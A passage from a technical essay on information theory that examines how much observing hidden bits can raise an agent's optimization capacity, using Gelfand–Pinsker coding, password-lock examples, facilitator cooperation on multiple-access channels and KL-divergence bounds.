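A writer who knows all the defects in advance can therefore store as much as if the reader knew them too.

### The Gelfand–Pinsker formula

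In 1980, Gelfand and Pinsker found the capacity of any channel with independent states that the sender knows in advance:

max [I(U;Y) − I(U;O)].

The new variable U is the symbol that the sender wants the receiver to identify. The sender can choose U's distribution separately for each state. It then computes the channel's input from U and the state. The maximum is over all choices of these distributions and of the rule for computing the input.

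The two terms come from the same kind of code as in the memory example. If the sender uses the channel N times at R bits per use, there are 2^(NR) messages. Each message has a bin of 2^(NR₀) sequences of U. To be nearly sure of finding a sequence that fits the states, the sender needs R₀ to be greater than I(U;O). The receiver must pick out the right sequence from all the bins, which requires R + R₀ to be less than I(U;Y). Both conditions can hold only if R is less than I(U;Y) − I(U;O). Jafar interprets the subtracted term as the overhead of telling the receiver how the sender has adapted to the state.

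For the memory, let U be the stuck value if the cell is stuck and a fair bit otherwise. The cell then always contains U. Since U is equally likely to be 0 or 1, I(U;Y) = 1. The state determines U when the cell is stuck and gives no information about U when it works, so I(U;O) = p. The difference is 1 − p, as in the table.

Shannon's formula is the special case in which the sender does not know future states. The sender must choose U independently of them, so I(U;O) is zero and only I(U;Y) remains. Each value of U then selects a policy, which is a map from states to inputs.

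Wentworth's model can also describe advance knowledge if we treat the whole memory as one environment. O is then the complete pattern of stuck cells, and A is everything the writer tries to store. A policy specifies the full contents to store for each pattern. In the three-cell example, the four messages correspond to four policies, and we can always tell from the outcome which one the writer used, so I(π;Y) can reach 2 bits. As a memory with independent defects grows, its sighted capacity per cell approaches the Gelfand–Pinsker value. Whether an agent has "present" or "advance" knowledge therefore depends partly on whether we count a series of choices as many actions or as one.

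In a famous application, a sender with limited power transmits a signal, and the receiver gets the sum of that signal, interference that the sender knows in advance, and noise that nobody knows. In the exclusive-or environment, the agent can always cancel the hidden bit, but here the interference may be much stronger than anything the sender can transmit. Costa proved that the capacity is still the same as it would be without interference, provided the interference and noise are both Gaussian. The problem is known as writing on dirty paper because the writer can see the dirt, while the reader can't tell it from ink.

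Suppose the noise has power 1, the sender has power 15 and the interference has power 224. If nobody knows the interference, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 15/225), or about 0.047 bits per use. If the sender knows it in advance, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 15) = 2 bits per use. Costa's method adapts the code to the interference rather than cancelling it. Keshet and colleagues describe a use in digital watermarking, where the original image acts as the interference and the sender must hide a message in it without noticeably changing it.

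### The advantage of advance knowledge

Jafar proved a limit on how much better advance knowledge can be than present knowledge. Let S_T be what the sender (the transmitter) knows about the state, and S_R what the receiver knows. Then

capacity with advance knowledge − capacity with present knowledge ≤ H(S_T|S_R).

The right-hand side is the average number of bits it would take to tell the receiver everything the sender knows about the state.

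To prove this, first suppose that the receiver does know everything the sender knows. Advance knowledge then has no advantage. The sender and receiver can agree on a separate code for each state and switch between them as the state changes, which requires only present knowledge. In the Gelfand–Pinsker formula, the receiver's output is now the pair (Y,S_R), and the quantity to maximize is

I(U;Y,S_R) − I(U;S_T).

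By the chain rule, the first term equals I(U;S_R) + I(U;Y|S_R). Since S_R includes everything in S_T, and U depends on S_R only through S_T, I(U;S_R) equals the subtracted term and the two cancel. This leaves I(U;Y|S_R), which a sender with present knowledge can also achieve.

Jafar also shows that giving a receiver n extra bits raises capacity by at most n bits. Telling the original receiver what the sender knows takes H(S_T|S_R) bits and makes the two capacities equal. Without those bits, each capacity is at most H(S_T|S_R) below this common value and never above it, so the two differ by at most H(S_T|S_R).

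In the memory with 10% of its cells stuck, the reader knows nothing about the defects, so the limit is the full entropy of a cell's state, 0.569 bits. The actual advantage is 0.9 − 0.714 = 0.186 bits, about a third of the limit.

The limit becomes tighter if the state changes slowly. Jafar considers a sender whose signal gets through only when a switch is closed, and is replaced by a random symbol when the switch is open. As with the stuck cells, seeing the switch's present position does not help the sender, whose choice has no effect when the switch is open. Suppose the channel carries 8 bits per use when the switch is closed, which is half the time. If the receiver also knew the switch's position, the capacity would be 4 bits per use. Without that knowledge, the capacity is at least 3 bits, because the position is only one bit. If the switch stays in each position for 100 uses at a time,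 one bit is enough to specify its position for all 100. That is 0.01 bits per use, so the capacity is at least 3.99 bits.

These limits apply only to the extra capacity that advance knowledge of the state provides over present knowledge. Jafar proved that a single bit about the present state can increase capacity by any amount compared with no knowledge.

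## How one observed bit can add many bits of optimization

### Even and odd inputs

In 2005, eighteen years before Wentworth asked his question, Jafar proved that one bit can raise capacity by any amount, which refutes the one-for-one rule. The proof is a single example. A channel accepts the whole numbers from 0 to 2N − 1, and its state O is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When O is 0, the channel passes even inputs unchanged and replaces odd ones with an erasure symbol. When O is 1, it passes odd inputs and erases even ones.

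A sender who cannot see O loses half of its inputs whatever it does. The other half of the time, the receiver learns the input exactly. An erasure tells the receiver nothing, because it is equally likely for every input. The sender does best by using all 2N inputs equally often, so the blind capacity is

½ log₂(2N) = ½ log₂ N + ½.

A sender who sees O can group the inputs into pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on) and use each pair to represent one message. The sender transmits the even member when O is 0 and the odd member when O is 1, and the receiver can tell which pair the input came from. The sender can also deliberately cause an erasure, which gives one more message. The sighted capacity is therefore log₂(N + 1). It cannot be higher, because only N + 1 outputs are possible for each value of O.

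With N = 2^20, or about a million inputs of each kind, the capacity rises from 10.5 bits to just over 20, so one observed bit adds about 9.5 bits. In general the gain is at least ½ log₂ N − ½, which grows without limit as N increases. The one-for-one rule still holds for very small channels. With one even and one odd input, the capacity rises only from 0.5 bits to 1. The rule first fails at N = 6, where the capacity rises from 1.79 bits to 2.81.

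The same bit is worth much less to the receiver. If the receiver sees O and the sender does not, an erasure reveals whether the input was even or odd, and the capacity for N = 2^20 rises from 10.5 bits to 11. This is consistent with Jafar's limit on what a receiver can gain from extra information. If W is the message and G is the extra information, then

I(W;Y,G) = I(W;Y) + I(W;G|Y),

and the last term cannot exceed the entropy of G. This argument assumes that the extra information leaves the output Y as it was. It does not apply to a sender, who can use the information to change the output.

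Jafar did not resolve how a sender could get such gains in practice. Real senders often rely on the receiver's reports, which describe only past states.

The 2023 discussion of Wentworth's question reached nearly the same example by trial and error. The commenter Yair Halberstadt first suggested a channel that deletes either all the 0s or all the 1s from a string, and only the sender might know which. Another commenter showed that knowing this doesn't help the sender. To send a number n between 0 and L, a sender who doesn't know which digits will survive can transmit n ones and L − n zeros. The receiver can work out n by counting the surviving digits. A sender who does know can do no better, because the receiver still sees only a count between 0 and L.

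In a repaired version, the channel passes a number only if its last binary digit matches O, and outputs 0 otherwise. This is Jafar's channel with 0 in place of the erasure symbol. If the numbers have n bits, a sender who sees O can convey n − 1 bits, compared with only about n/2 for a sender who does not.

### A password in front of a channel

Wentworth then gave a more extreme counterexample, in which the hidden variable is a random 50-bit password. The agent's action is a million-bit message and a guess at the password. The outcome is the message if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. We can call an environment a lock if actions take effect only when part of the action matches the hidden variable.

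A blind agent guesses correctly with probability 2^(−50), or about one in 10^15. Its capacity is therefore about 1,000,000 × 2^(−50) bits, or roughly a billionth of a bit. An agent that sees the password has a capacity of a million bits, a gain of 20,000 bits for each of the 50 bits it observed. A longer message would increase the gain with the same password.

Suppose a smaller lock has a 3-bit password and an 8-bit message, and a wrong guess produces a separate outcome, "closed". A blind agent opens the lock one time in eight, whichever guess it makes, so whether the lock opens reveals nothing about the agent's goal. When it opens, the outcome reveals all 8 bits of the message. The blind capacity is therefore ⅛ × 8 = 1 bit. An agent that sees the password can produce any of the 256 messages, or leave the lock closed by guessing wrong on purpose, so its capacity is log₂ 257 ≈ 8.01 bits.

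The gain is larger if we measure optimization by KL divergence and take uniformly random actions as the reference. There are 2^11 = 2,048 possible actions, and for any given password exactly one of them produces a particular message. Under random actions, each message therefore has probability 1/2,048, and the lock stays closed 7/8 of the time. An agent that sees the password can make its chosen message certain, for a divergence of log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits. A blind agent can only raise the probability of its chosen message to ⅛, and the lock still stays closed 7/8 of the time. Its divergence is

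⅛ log₂(2,048/8) + ⅞ log₂ 1 = 1 bit.

We can also apply the rank measure and entropy reduction, again with random actions as the default. For the rank measure, suppose the agent wants one particular message and likes "closed" least.

| Measure | Blind agent | Sighted agent | Gain from 3 observed bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1 | 8.01 | 7.01 |
| KL divergence | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Rank measure (average score) | 1.38 | 11 | 9.63 |
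| Entropy reduction | 1 | 1.54 | 0.54 |

Entropy reduction gives a very different result because the lock usually stays closed under random actions, so the outcome has only 1.54 bits of entropy by default. No agent can remove more than that. By this measure, the one-for-one rule holds for the small lock.

The lock also shows how Wentworth's theorem, that optimization cannot grow as its effects spread, can fail to apply. An agent that sees the password and always sends the same message makes guesses that match the password. Since the password is random, the guesses look random to anyone who does not know it. Only the 8 message bits differ from random behavior, so the divergence of the agent's actions is 8 bits, but the divergence of the outcome is 11. The theorem assumes that the environment responds to a given action in the same way with and without the optimizer. That assumption fails here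 because a given guess always opens the lock when this agent makes it, but only one time in eight when the guess is random.

### What the observation unlocks

The million-bit channel exists before the agent sees the password, and the agent can compose any of the channel's messages without knowing the password. But it lacks a way to make those messages take effect. Seeing the password supplies only the 50 missing bits and creates no new capacity.

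In the exclusive-or environment, the hidden bit affects only one bit of the outcome, so observing it restores at most one bit of control. In a lock, a few hidden bits determine the effect of all the other bits of the action.

A large gain therefore requires many different actions to be available on the other side of the lock. Suppose a 50-bit password opens an ordinary door and does nothing else. An agent that knows the password can choose only whether the door is open or closed, so its capacity is 1 bit, however hard the password is to guess. One critic made a similar point about a button that opens many doors at once. Pressing it can produce a very specific arrangement of the world, but the person with the button can choose between only two arrangements.

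Another commenter saw a parallel in language models. A model trained only to predict text is a poor assistant, but a fairly small amount of further optimization makes it a good one, because it already has the abilities it needs. The parallel is loose, since this optimization changes the model's behavior and does not give it the value of a hidden variable.

### The value of the last bit

Suppose the agent sees only some of the 50 password bits and has to guess the rest. Each additional bit it sees doubles its chance of opening the lock, and so roughly doubles the capacity.

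| Password bits seen | Capacity in bits (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000000009 |
| 10 | 0.0000009 |
| 20 | 0.0009 |
| 30 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 977 |
| 49 | 500,000 |
| 50 | 1,000,000 |

The first 30 bits of the password together add less than one bit of capacity, and the last bit adds half a million. An agent that sees 35 or fewer bits gains fewer bits than it observes, so the one-for-one rule holds up to that point but fails from the 36th bit onward.

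The last bit is so valuable only because the agent already has the other 49. The agent could learn the bits in any order and the last one would always have the same effect, so it would be misleading to credit the half million to whichever bit comes last.

In some environments, the earlier bits don't help until the last one arrives. Suppose the state of Jafar's channel is 0 if an even number of 50 fair hidden bits are 1s, and 1 otherwise. A sender who has seen 49 of the bits can do no better than chance at guessing the state, because the remaining bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With N = 2^20, the capacity stays at 10.5 bits until the sender sees the last hidden bit, then jumps to 20 bits.

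A commenter on Wentworth's question gave a similar example with a hash function, which scrambles its input so that an observer missing one piece of it cannot predict the output. Another participant replied that an agent missing one bit can prepare one action for each value of the bit. If it can take only one of them, it picks the right one half the time. Guessing helps a lot with the password, where an agent that knows 49 bits has half the capacity of one that knows all 50, but it doesn't help in the exclusive-or environment, where an agent that has to guess the hidden bit has no control.

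The commenter who brought up the hash function later accepted that a very valuable last bit need not violate the one-for-one rule. The rule limits the total gain from all the observed bits, and the last bit's gain may come from making the earlier bits useful. In the version with 50 hidden bits, the total gain is about 9.5 bits, well within the rule. The original version of Jafar's channel breaks the rule because its state is a single bit, which the sender can observe directly.

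### Whether locks are artificial

One commenter felt that the password example was something of a cheat, because locks work this way by design. If the whole world worked like a lock, a short formula or gesture would have enormous effects, as in magic. The commenter suggested that the one-for-one rule might still hold in environments more like ordinary physical systems.

Another participant disagreed, because a small amount of knowledge often gives people a lot of power. Maxwell's equations describe electricity and magnetism in only a few lines, but they make it possible to design electronics. Knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, lets people produce huge quantities of fertilizer and explosives.

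A commenter answered that these are facts about the laws of nature, not about the state of the world. Laws are regular, so we can write them down briefly and reuse them. A factory running the Haber process also needs to know what is in its tanks and how pure it is, and the commenter argued that the amount of this knowledge grows roughly in proportion to the output. The laws also took many experiments to discover, and a full count of the bits would include their results.

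In Wentworth's model, the hidden variable O is part of the state of the world, and the rule P(Y|A,O) by which the environment responds is fixed. Both the blind and the sighted agent can plan with full knowledge of that rule. But someone who discovers a useful catalyst has learned something about the rule itself. We could treat the catalyst's identity as a hidden variable, but it would take the same value every time, whereas the model averages over the hidden variable's possible values.

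Other critics pointed out that a password is useless to someone who knows nothing else. Suppose a 40-bit password opens the account of the richest player in an online game. Only someone who already knows how to play can benefit from it, so perhaps we should count that knowledge too. This is a fair point about the total information an agent needs, but it doesn't make the one-for-one rule correct, because the rule compares two agents that both know how to play, only one of which can see the password.

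The objection that locks are artificial is about how common they are, not about whether the rule is true. Bank passwords, safe combinations and launch codes are real examples of a few bits controlling very large effects. However, people designed all of them, and a lock also requires physical resources that a capacity calculation leaves out.

### Several agents and a facilitator

Research on cooperation between senders suggests that a few bits can produce large gains without being anything like a password. In a multiple-access channel, two senders transmit separate messages at the same time to one receiver, as when two phones share a cell tower. Neither sender knows the other's message, which is a hidden variable that affects what the receiver gets. Before transmission begins, a facilitator that can read both messages sends the senders a few bits of advice. The question is how much this advice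 can raise the total capacity, the largest combined rate at which the two senders can transmit.

The first result came from a specially built channel in *On the Power of Cooperation* (2014). Each of the two senders chooses one of 2^m inputs, so it could transmit up to m bits on its own. The receiver sees both inputs if the pair is "good" and only an erasure if it is "bad". In any large enough block of pairs, almost all are bad. However, if we fix one sender's input and divide the other's possible inputs into groups of 2^g consecutive inputs, with g only slightly larger than log₂ m, every group contains at least one good partner.

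With a facilitator, the first sender transmits its m-bit message unchanged. The second sender's message has m − g bits and selects a group of 2^g inputs. The facilitator finds the input in that group that makes a good pair with the first sender's input, and uses g bits to tell the second sender which one it is. Both messages always get through, for a total of 2m − g bits. Without a facilitator, the senders keep choosing bad pairs, and their total is at most about 1.24m bits when m is large. The facilitator's g bits therefore add at least about 0.76m − g bits to the total.

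If m = 1,000,000 is large enough for these limits to apply, about 24 bits of advice would add roughly 760,000 bits. In this channel, each sender's input acts as a password for the other's. The second sender needs to know only which of a few inputs will fit the first sender's message, not the whole message.

This channel is as contrived as a password, but a facilitator can also help on a much simpler one. Each of two senders transmits a 0 or a 1, and the receiver sees the sum, which is 0, 1 or 2. If the senders choose their bits independently and at random, the sum is 1 with probability 1/2 and carries 1.5 bits, the most they can achieve without cooperating. The sum would carry more if its three values were equally likely, which requires the senders to choose different bits only a third of the time.

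Kosut, Langberg and Effros (2025), in *Switched Feedback for the Multiple-Access Channel*, give the entropy of the sum as h(q) + 1 − q, where q is the probability that the two input bits differ and h is again the entropy of a biased coin. The facilitator must send advice to make the inputs depend on each other this way. Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2015), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Cooperation (Extended Version)*, show that it is enough to send as many bits as the mutual information between the inputs, here 1 − h(q) per use.

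| Probability that the inputs differ | Bits of advice per use | Extra capacity per use | Extra capacity per bit of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0817 | 0.0850 | 1.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.0290 | 0.0710 | 2.4 |
| 0.49 | 0.000289 | 0.00971 | 34 |
| 0.499 | 0.00000289 | 0.000997 | 346 |

The gain in capacity per bit of advice grows without limit as the amount of advice shrinks. If q is below one half by a small amount d, the gain is close to d, but the advice takes only about 2.9d² bits. Making d ten times smaller therefore makes the gain about ten times smaller and the amount of advice about a hundred times smaller. Even so, no amount of advice can add more than 0.085 bits per use of this channel.

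In *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the k-user MAC* (2016), Noorzad and colleagues proved that this pattern is widespread. The return per bit of advice tends to infinity as the amount of advice tends to zero whenever some coordinated way of choosing inputs does better than independent choices and uses only combinations of inputs that already occur when the senders choose independently. The result also covers a standard model of radio, in which the receiver gets the sum of two power-limited signals and Gaussian noise. If each signal is 100 times as powerful as the noise and the facilitator sends each sender 0.0001 bits per use, the total capacity rises by about 0.012 bits, or 60 times the total advice sent to both senders.

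The gain can also depend on whether the receiver knows the state of the channel. In an example from *The Benefit of Encoder Cooperation in the Presence of State Information* (2017), the return is unbounded if the receiver knows the state, but the facilitator cannot raise the total capacity at all if the receiver does not.

### A single bit for the whole transmission

These facilitators give more advice the longer the senders transmit. Langberg and Effros (2016), in *On the Capacity Advantage of a Single Bit*, asked whether one bit, sent only once, could raise a network's capacity. In their example, the first sender transmits a letter (a, b, A or B) and the second transmits a digit (0 or 1). The receiver always learns the digit. It also learns the letter, except that it cannot tell a from b when the digit is 0, or A from B when the digit is 1.

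A facilitator that observes both planned sequences can use one bit to tell the first sender whether to swap capital and small letters throughout. The swap makes every ambiguous letter clear and every clear letter ambiguous, so one of the two versions has at most half of its letters ambiguous, and the facilitator picks that one. With this bit and a fixed number of others sent to the receiver, the senders can transmit at rates of 1.24 and 1 bits per use. Without these bits, they cannot reach even 1.19 and 0.97. If we add the one-bit links one at a time, the capacity must increase at some step, so a single bit can increase the capacity of some network.

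The result applies when the chance of error must be small for every possible pair of messages. Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2016), in *Can Negligible Cooperation Increase Network Reliability?*, showed that with help from a facilitator that knows both messages, the senders can meet this strict standard at any rates they could achieve under the looser standard of a small average error. The amount of advice the facilitator must give per channel use becomes negligible as the transmission gets longer.

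Under the looser standard, a single bit can help two senders transmit more in a limited number of channel uses, although it cannot raise the channel's total capacity. Kosut, Effros and Langberg (2021), in *Every Bit Counts*, found that one bit of advice can add a number of message bits proportional to √n over n uses. The senders prepare two pairs of signals for each pair of messages, and the facilitator uses its bit to select the pair of signals that suits the channel better. For the channel that adds two bits, their formula gives about 520 extra message bits from that one bit over a million uses, if the senders accept a 1% chance of error. This is a small improvement compared with the roughly 1.5 million bits the senders can transmit in that time.

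### Direct links between the senders

Two senders who exchange information directly, without a facilitator, cannot achieve such large returns. Suppose the first can send C₁₂ bits per use to the second, and the second can send C₂₁ bits back. Let U be the information they share as a result. Willems showed that their total rate is at most

I(X₁,X₂;Y|U) + C₁₂ + C₂₁,

where X₁ and X₂ are their inputs to the channel. Once we know U, the two inputs are independent, so the first term cannot exceed the total capacity without cooperation. The gain is therefore at most C₁₂ + C₂₁, the combined capacity of the links.

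In the channel with good and bad pairs, for example, the second sender needs only g bits of advice, but those bits depend on both messages. The first sender cannot work out which bits to send because it does not know the second's message, whereas the facilitator can because it has read both.

With three senders, direct links between them can have the same effect as a facilitator. In an arrangement described by Noorzad and colleagues, two senders describe their messages to the third, which then acts as the facilitator by sending advice back to both. On some channels, the gain per bit of advice is again unbounded.

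The one-for-one limit still holds if we count the bits the facilitator receives instead of the bits it sends. If each sender told the other everything it tells the facilitator, both could work out the facilitator's advice themselves. Noorzad and colleagues point out that direct links carrying this information would therefore be at least as useful as the facilitator. Direct links between two senders can add no more than their own capacity, so the facilitator can never raise the total capacity by more than the number of bits it receives.

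## Upper limits on what an observation can add

One bit of information about a hidden variable can be worth any number of bits to the agent that acts on it, but Jafar's limit for receivers implies that it is worth at most one bit to someone who only watches the outcome. This limit, which we can call the receiver theorem, holds whatever the information is about, including the channel's present state, its future states or the message itself. A hint that repeats one new bit of the message each time the channel is used can reach the limit.

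For an agent, the receiver is the imaginary onlooker who tries to work out the goal from the outcome. In the small lock described earlier, with a 3-bit password and an 8-bit message, the blind capacity is 1 bit. If the onlooker learns the password, the capacity rises to 1.54 bits, because a closed lock now shows that the agent guessed some other password. If the agent learns the password instead, the capacity rises to 8.01 bits.

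We can use the receiver theorem to put an upper limit on what an agent gains from an observation, even though the theorem does not cover what the agent itself learns. To do this, we compare an agent that makes the observation with one that does not, but whose onlooker gets a hint.

### A limit based on blind capacity

After finding the password example, Wentworth asked whether the capacity of a blind agent limits how much an observation can add. One commenter saw no reason to expect any limit, whether a factor of 2 or 100. Wentworth suggested a rough argument for a limit. A blind agent can always guess the value of the hidden variable and act on that guess. If the guess has probability p of being right, the agent should do at least p times as well as it would if it knew the value.

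This is almost correct, and the receiver theorem supplies the missing step. Let C_o be the capacity of the environment when the hidden variable O has the value o and everyone knows it, and let p(o) be the probability of that value. Suppose a blind agent bets on o, by choosing its actions as if it knew that O = o. Suppose also that someone tells the onlooker whether the bet was right. The bet is right with probability p(o), and the outcome then carries C_o bits about the goal, so the average is at least p(o)C_o. The hint is a yes-or-no answer with an entropy of h(p(o)), where h is again the entropy of a biased coin. Taking it away therefore costs at most h(p(o)) bits, so

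C_blind ≥ p(o)C_o − h(p(o)).

Now consider an agent that sees O. Telling the onlooker O as well cannot lower the capacity. The two of them can then use the best method for each value of O, which gives an average of Σp(o)C_o. This is the largest of the capacities that Lapidoth and Wang (2023), in *State-Dependent DMC with a Causal Helper*, compare. So

C_sighted ≤ Σ p(o)C_o.

The first inequality shows that each term p(o)C_o is at most C_blind + h(p(o)). If O has k possible values, adding up the terms gives

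C_sighted ≤ k·C_blind + Σ h(p(o)).

When O consists of n independent fair bits, k is 2^n, and the sum of the entropies is n plus a number that rises from 1 toward log₂ e ≈ 1.443 as n increases. Therefore

C_sighted ≤ 2^n·C_blind + n + 1.45.

For a single fair bit, the limit is 2·C_blind + 2.

The exclusive-or environment shows why the entropy terms are necessary. If everyone knows the hidden bit, the capacity is 1 bit. A blind agent that bets on the hidden bit being 0 has zero capacity, because the onlooker cannot tell when the bet was right. Wentworth's rough argument would imply a capacity of half a bit, because the bet is right half the time.

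The table compares this limit with the actual capacities of four environments. It also includes a simpler limit based on the number of available actions.

| Environment | Bits observed | Blind capacity | Sighted capacity | Limit from blind capacity | Limit from actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Even and odd inputs, N = 2^20 | 1 | 10.5 | 20.0 | 23 | 21 |
| Small lock | 3 | 1 | 8.01 | 12.35 | 11 |
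| 50-bit password, million-bit message | 50 | 0.0000000009 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,051 | 1,000,050 |

The last row shows that the factor of 2^n cannot be improved in general. Seeing the password multiplies the capacity by almost exactly 2^50.

### Doubling with each bit

The participants in the 2023 discussion had guessed something close to this. From the example with even and odd numbers, Wentworth expected one observed bit could roughly double an agent's capacity and add a little more. Another participant suggested tripling as a safe limit, provided the blind agent could reliably send at least one bit, and then tightened the limit to doubling plus the capacity needed to send one bit.

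The derivation confirms the guess for a fair bit, with 2 bits as the extra amount, and makes the proviso unnecessary. In the exclusive-or environment, a blind agent has zero capacity, so tripling it still gives zero, but observing the hidden bit raises the agent's capacity to 1 bit.

The same limit applies to each further bit an agent observes. If the agent has already seen some of the hidden variable, we can treat each of its policies for using that information as a single action and repeat the argument for the next bit. One more fair bit can therefore raise the capacity to at most twice its previous value plus 2 bits. In the lock with the million-bit message, the last bit of the password raises the capacity from 500,000 bits to 1,000,000, which is within this limit.

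The limit also sets a minimum on an agent's blind capacity. If an agent has a capacity of 20 bits after observing one fair bit, its blind capacity must have been at least 9 bits. Observing a single fair bit therefore can't turn a nearly powerless agent into a very powerful one. If the agent observes 50 bits instead, the limit allows its blind capacity to be negligible for any practical purpose.

### When a blind agent has no control at all

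If the blind capacity is exactly zero, the one-for-one rule holds for any number of independent fair bits. In this case every action gives a blind agent the same distribution of outcomes, which we can call Q. Now take any policy π of a sighted agent. The probability that O has the value o and the outcome is y is

p(o)P(y|π(o),o).

The probability that the agent observes o and gets the outcome y is at most Q(y), because a blind agent that always plays the action π(o) gets y at least that often. Summing this bound over the k values of O shows that the policy produces y with probability at most k·Q(y), so the KL divergence of its outcomes from Q is at most log₂ k.

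The mutual information I(π;Y) is the average KL divergence of each policy's outcomes from the mixture of all of them. Measuring the divergences from Q instead cannot lower this average, so the sighted capacity is at most log₂ k, which is n for n fair bits.

The one-for-one rule can therefore fail for fair bits only if a blind agent has some control, though a little can be enough. In the lock with the 50-bit password, the blind capacity is about a billionth of a bit, and the sighted capacity exceeds the rule's limit by 999,950 bits.

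In the other direction, Lapidoth and Wang proved that one bit from a helper that sees the channel's state can make the capacity positive whenever it would be positive if both the sender and the receiver knew the state. Under that condition, there is some state in which two inputs produce different distributions of outputs. The helper uses its bit to tell the sender whether the channel is in that state. If it is, the sender chooses between the two inputs according to its message, and otherwise it always sends the same input. The output then depends at least slightly on the message, so the capacity is positive.

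Which bit the helper sends can matter a lot. Suppose O is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1,023, and the outcome is A + O, wrapping around to 0 after 1,023. A blind agent has no control. If the agent learns only whether O is 0 and uses two policies of the kind in Lapidoth and Wang's proof, the outcome carries about 0.0006 bits of information about its goal. If it learns whether O is below 512, it can choose which half of the range the outcome falls in by adding either 0 or 512. This gives 1 bit, the most that a single fair bit can add here.

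### Seeing what the onlooker cannot

The limit Σp(o)C_o assumes that the onlooker also knows O. If only the agent sees O, it may fall far short of this limit. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a hidden bit O affects the outcome. If the coin lands heads, the environment outputs A ⊕ O, and if it lands tails, it outputs A. The onlooker sees the environment's output and the coin, while the agent sees O but not the coin.

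If the onlooker also knew O, it could always recover A, so the capacity would be 1 bit. If only the agent knows O, it must decide whether to cancel the hidden bit. Cancelling it works only when the coin lands heads, and leaving it alone works only when the coin lands tails. Either way, the agent transmits its bit successfully half the time, and the capacity is half a bit, the same as for a blind agent.

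*Virtual Signaling of CSIT via Non-Signaling Assistance* (2025) considers a version of this example with larger numbers, in which the channel multiplies the interference by a random number that only the receiver sees. The difference between the two capacities can then be arbitrarily large, even if the sender knows all the interference in advance. The difference would disappear if the sender and receiver shared a hypothetical pair of devices whose outputs depended jointly on both inputs but which could not transmit a message by themselves.

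### The limit set by the agent's actions

An agent with m possible actions can never have a capacity above log₂ m bits, whatever it observes. To see this, let the onlooker know O. For any given value of O, the goal affects the outcome only through the action, so the outcome cannot reveal more about the goal than the action does. The action has at most log₂ m bits of entropy. Telling the onlooker O cannot have lowered the capacity, so the same limit holds without it:

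C_sighted ≤ log₂|A|,

where |A| is the number of actions.

Wentworth's second argument for doubling was based on the number of policies. With m actions and k possible observations, the logarithm of that number is k·log₂ m. Observing one more bit doubles k, so it doubles the logarithm too. The number of policies does limit how many distributions of outcomes an agent can produce, but usually very loosely. With two actions and ten observed bits, the argument would allow an agent 1,024 bits, but its actions limit it to 1 bit.

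In all four environments in the table, the limit from actions is at least as low as the limit from blind capacity, because nearly everything the agent can do has some effect once it knows the hidden variable. The limit from blind capacity is more useful when many actions have no effect. If we give the exclusive-or agent 20 more switches that do nothing, the limit from its actions rises from 1 bit to 21 bits, but its blind capacity is still zero, so a fair hidden bit can still add at most 1 bit.

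### A limit for KL divergence

Wentworth's earlier theorem, that optimization measured by KL divergence cannot grow as its effects spread, can fail when an agent observes a hidden variable that also affects the outcome. We can repair it by including the hidden variable in the first stage. Let P be the distribution with the agent at work, and let R be a reference in which the action is independent of O. The hidden variable has the same distribution in both. The environment also responds in the same way to any given combination of A and O, so the theorem applies if we treat the pair (A,O) as the first stage and Y as the second:

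D(P(Y)‖R(Y)) ≤ D(P(A,O)‖R(A)P(O)).

The right-hand side is the average of log₂[P(a,o)/(R(a)P(o))]. Multiplying and dividing by P(a) inside the logarithm splits it into two parts:

log₂[P(a,o)/(P(a)P(o))] + log₂[P(a)/R(a)].

The average of the first part is the mutual information between action and hidden variable, and the average of the second is the divergence of the agent's actions from the reference. Therefore

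D(P(Y)‖R(Y)) ≤ D(P(A)‖R(A)) + I(A;O).

The bits of optimization on the outcome are at most the bits on the action plus the bits that the action carries about the hidden variable.

In the small lock, with uniformly random actions as the reference, an agent that sees the password and always sends the same message puts 8 bits of optimization into its actions. Its actions also carry 3 bits of information about the password, so the limit is 8 + 3 = 11 bits, which the agent achieves.

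Suppose a blind agent always sends the same message and guesses the password at random. It has the same distribution of actions as the sighted agent, but its actions carry no information about the password, so its limit is 8 bits. Observing the password therefore raises the limit by 3 bits, one for each bit observed, but raises the amount achieved by 10 bits, from 1 to 11.

The probability of the chosen message explains the missing bits. It is 1/2,048 under random actions, 1/8 for the blind agent and 1 for the sighted agent. The blind agent makes the message 256 times more likely, or 8 bits, but the message gets through only an eighth of the time, so those 8 bits count as just 1 in the average that defines KL divergence. The sighted agent makes the message another 8 times more likely, which adds 3 bits, and all 11 bits count because the message always gets through. Observing the password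 therefore provides 3 bits and also makes the other 7 of the blind agent's 8 bits count.

With random actions as the reference, the limit simplifies to log₂|A| − H(A|O). This is at most log₂|A|, which is also the upper limit on capacity. A blind agent can reach this maximum, with 11 bits of optimization in its action, by fixing both its guess and its message. But it still achieves only 1 bit on the outcome, because its guess is wrong seven times in eight.

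### A one-for-one rule that does hold

The limit becomes simpler if the reference is the agent's own behavior with the observations taken away. Suppose the agent takes each action as often as before, but without regard to O. Then P(A) and R(A) are the same, and only the mutual information remains:

D(P(Y)‖R(Y)) ≤ I(A;O).

*Do-Divergence* proves this result and applies it to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that opens and closes a tiny door between the two halves of a container of gas. If the demon operates the door without looking, each molecule is equally likely to end up on either side. If it looks and gathers all the molecules on the right, each molecule's chance of being there doubles from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1 bit per molecule. Gathering n molecules this way therefore requires the demon's actions to carry at least n bits of information about them.

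The demon could manage by watching only a small area around the door, because the theorem limits how much information its actions must carry, not where it has to look to get that information.

In the small lock example, the sighted agent always opens the lock, while its blind version opens it one time in eight. The divergence between them is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, exactly the information in the password. The one-for-one rule therefore holds if we measure how far observation moves the outcome from what the same actions would produce blindly. It fails if we measure each agent's divergence from random actions and subtract, because KL divergences do not add up like distances along a line. The divergence from random actions is 1 bit for the blind version and 11 bits for the sighted agent, a difference of 10 bits rather than 3.

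### Help with additive noise

In some environments, each bit of observation adds one bit of capacity, as Wentworth conjectured. The best-studied case is a channel whose output is the sum of the sender's signal and random noise. A helper sees the noise and can describe it to the sender over an error-free link that carries R bits per use. The receiver does not get the description.

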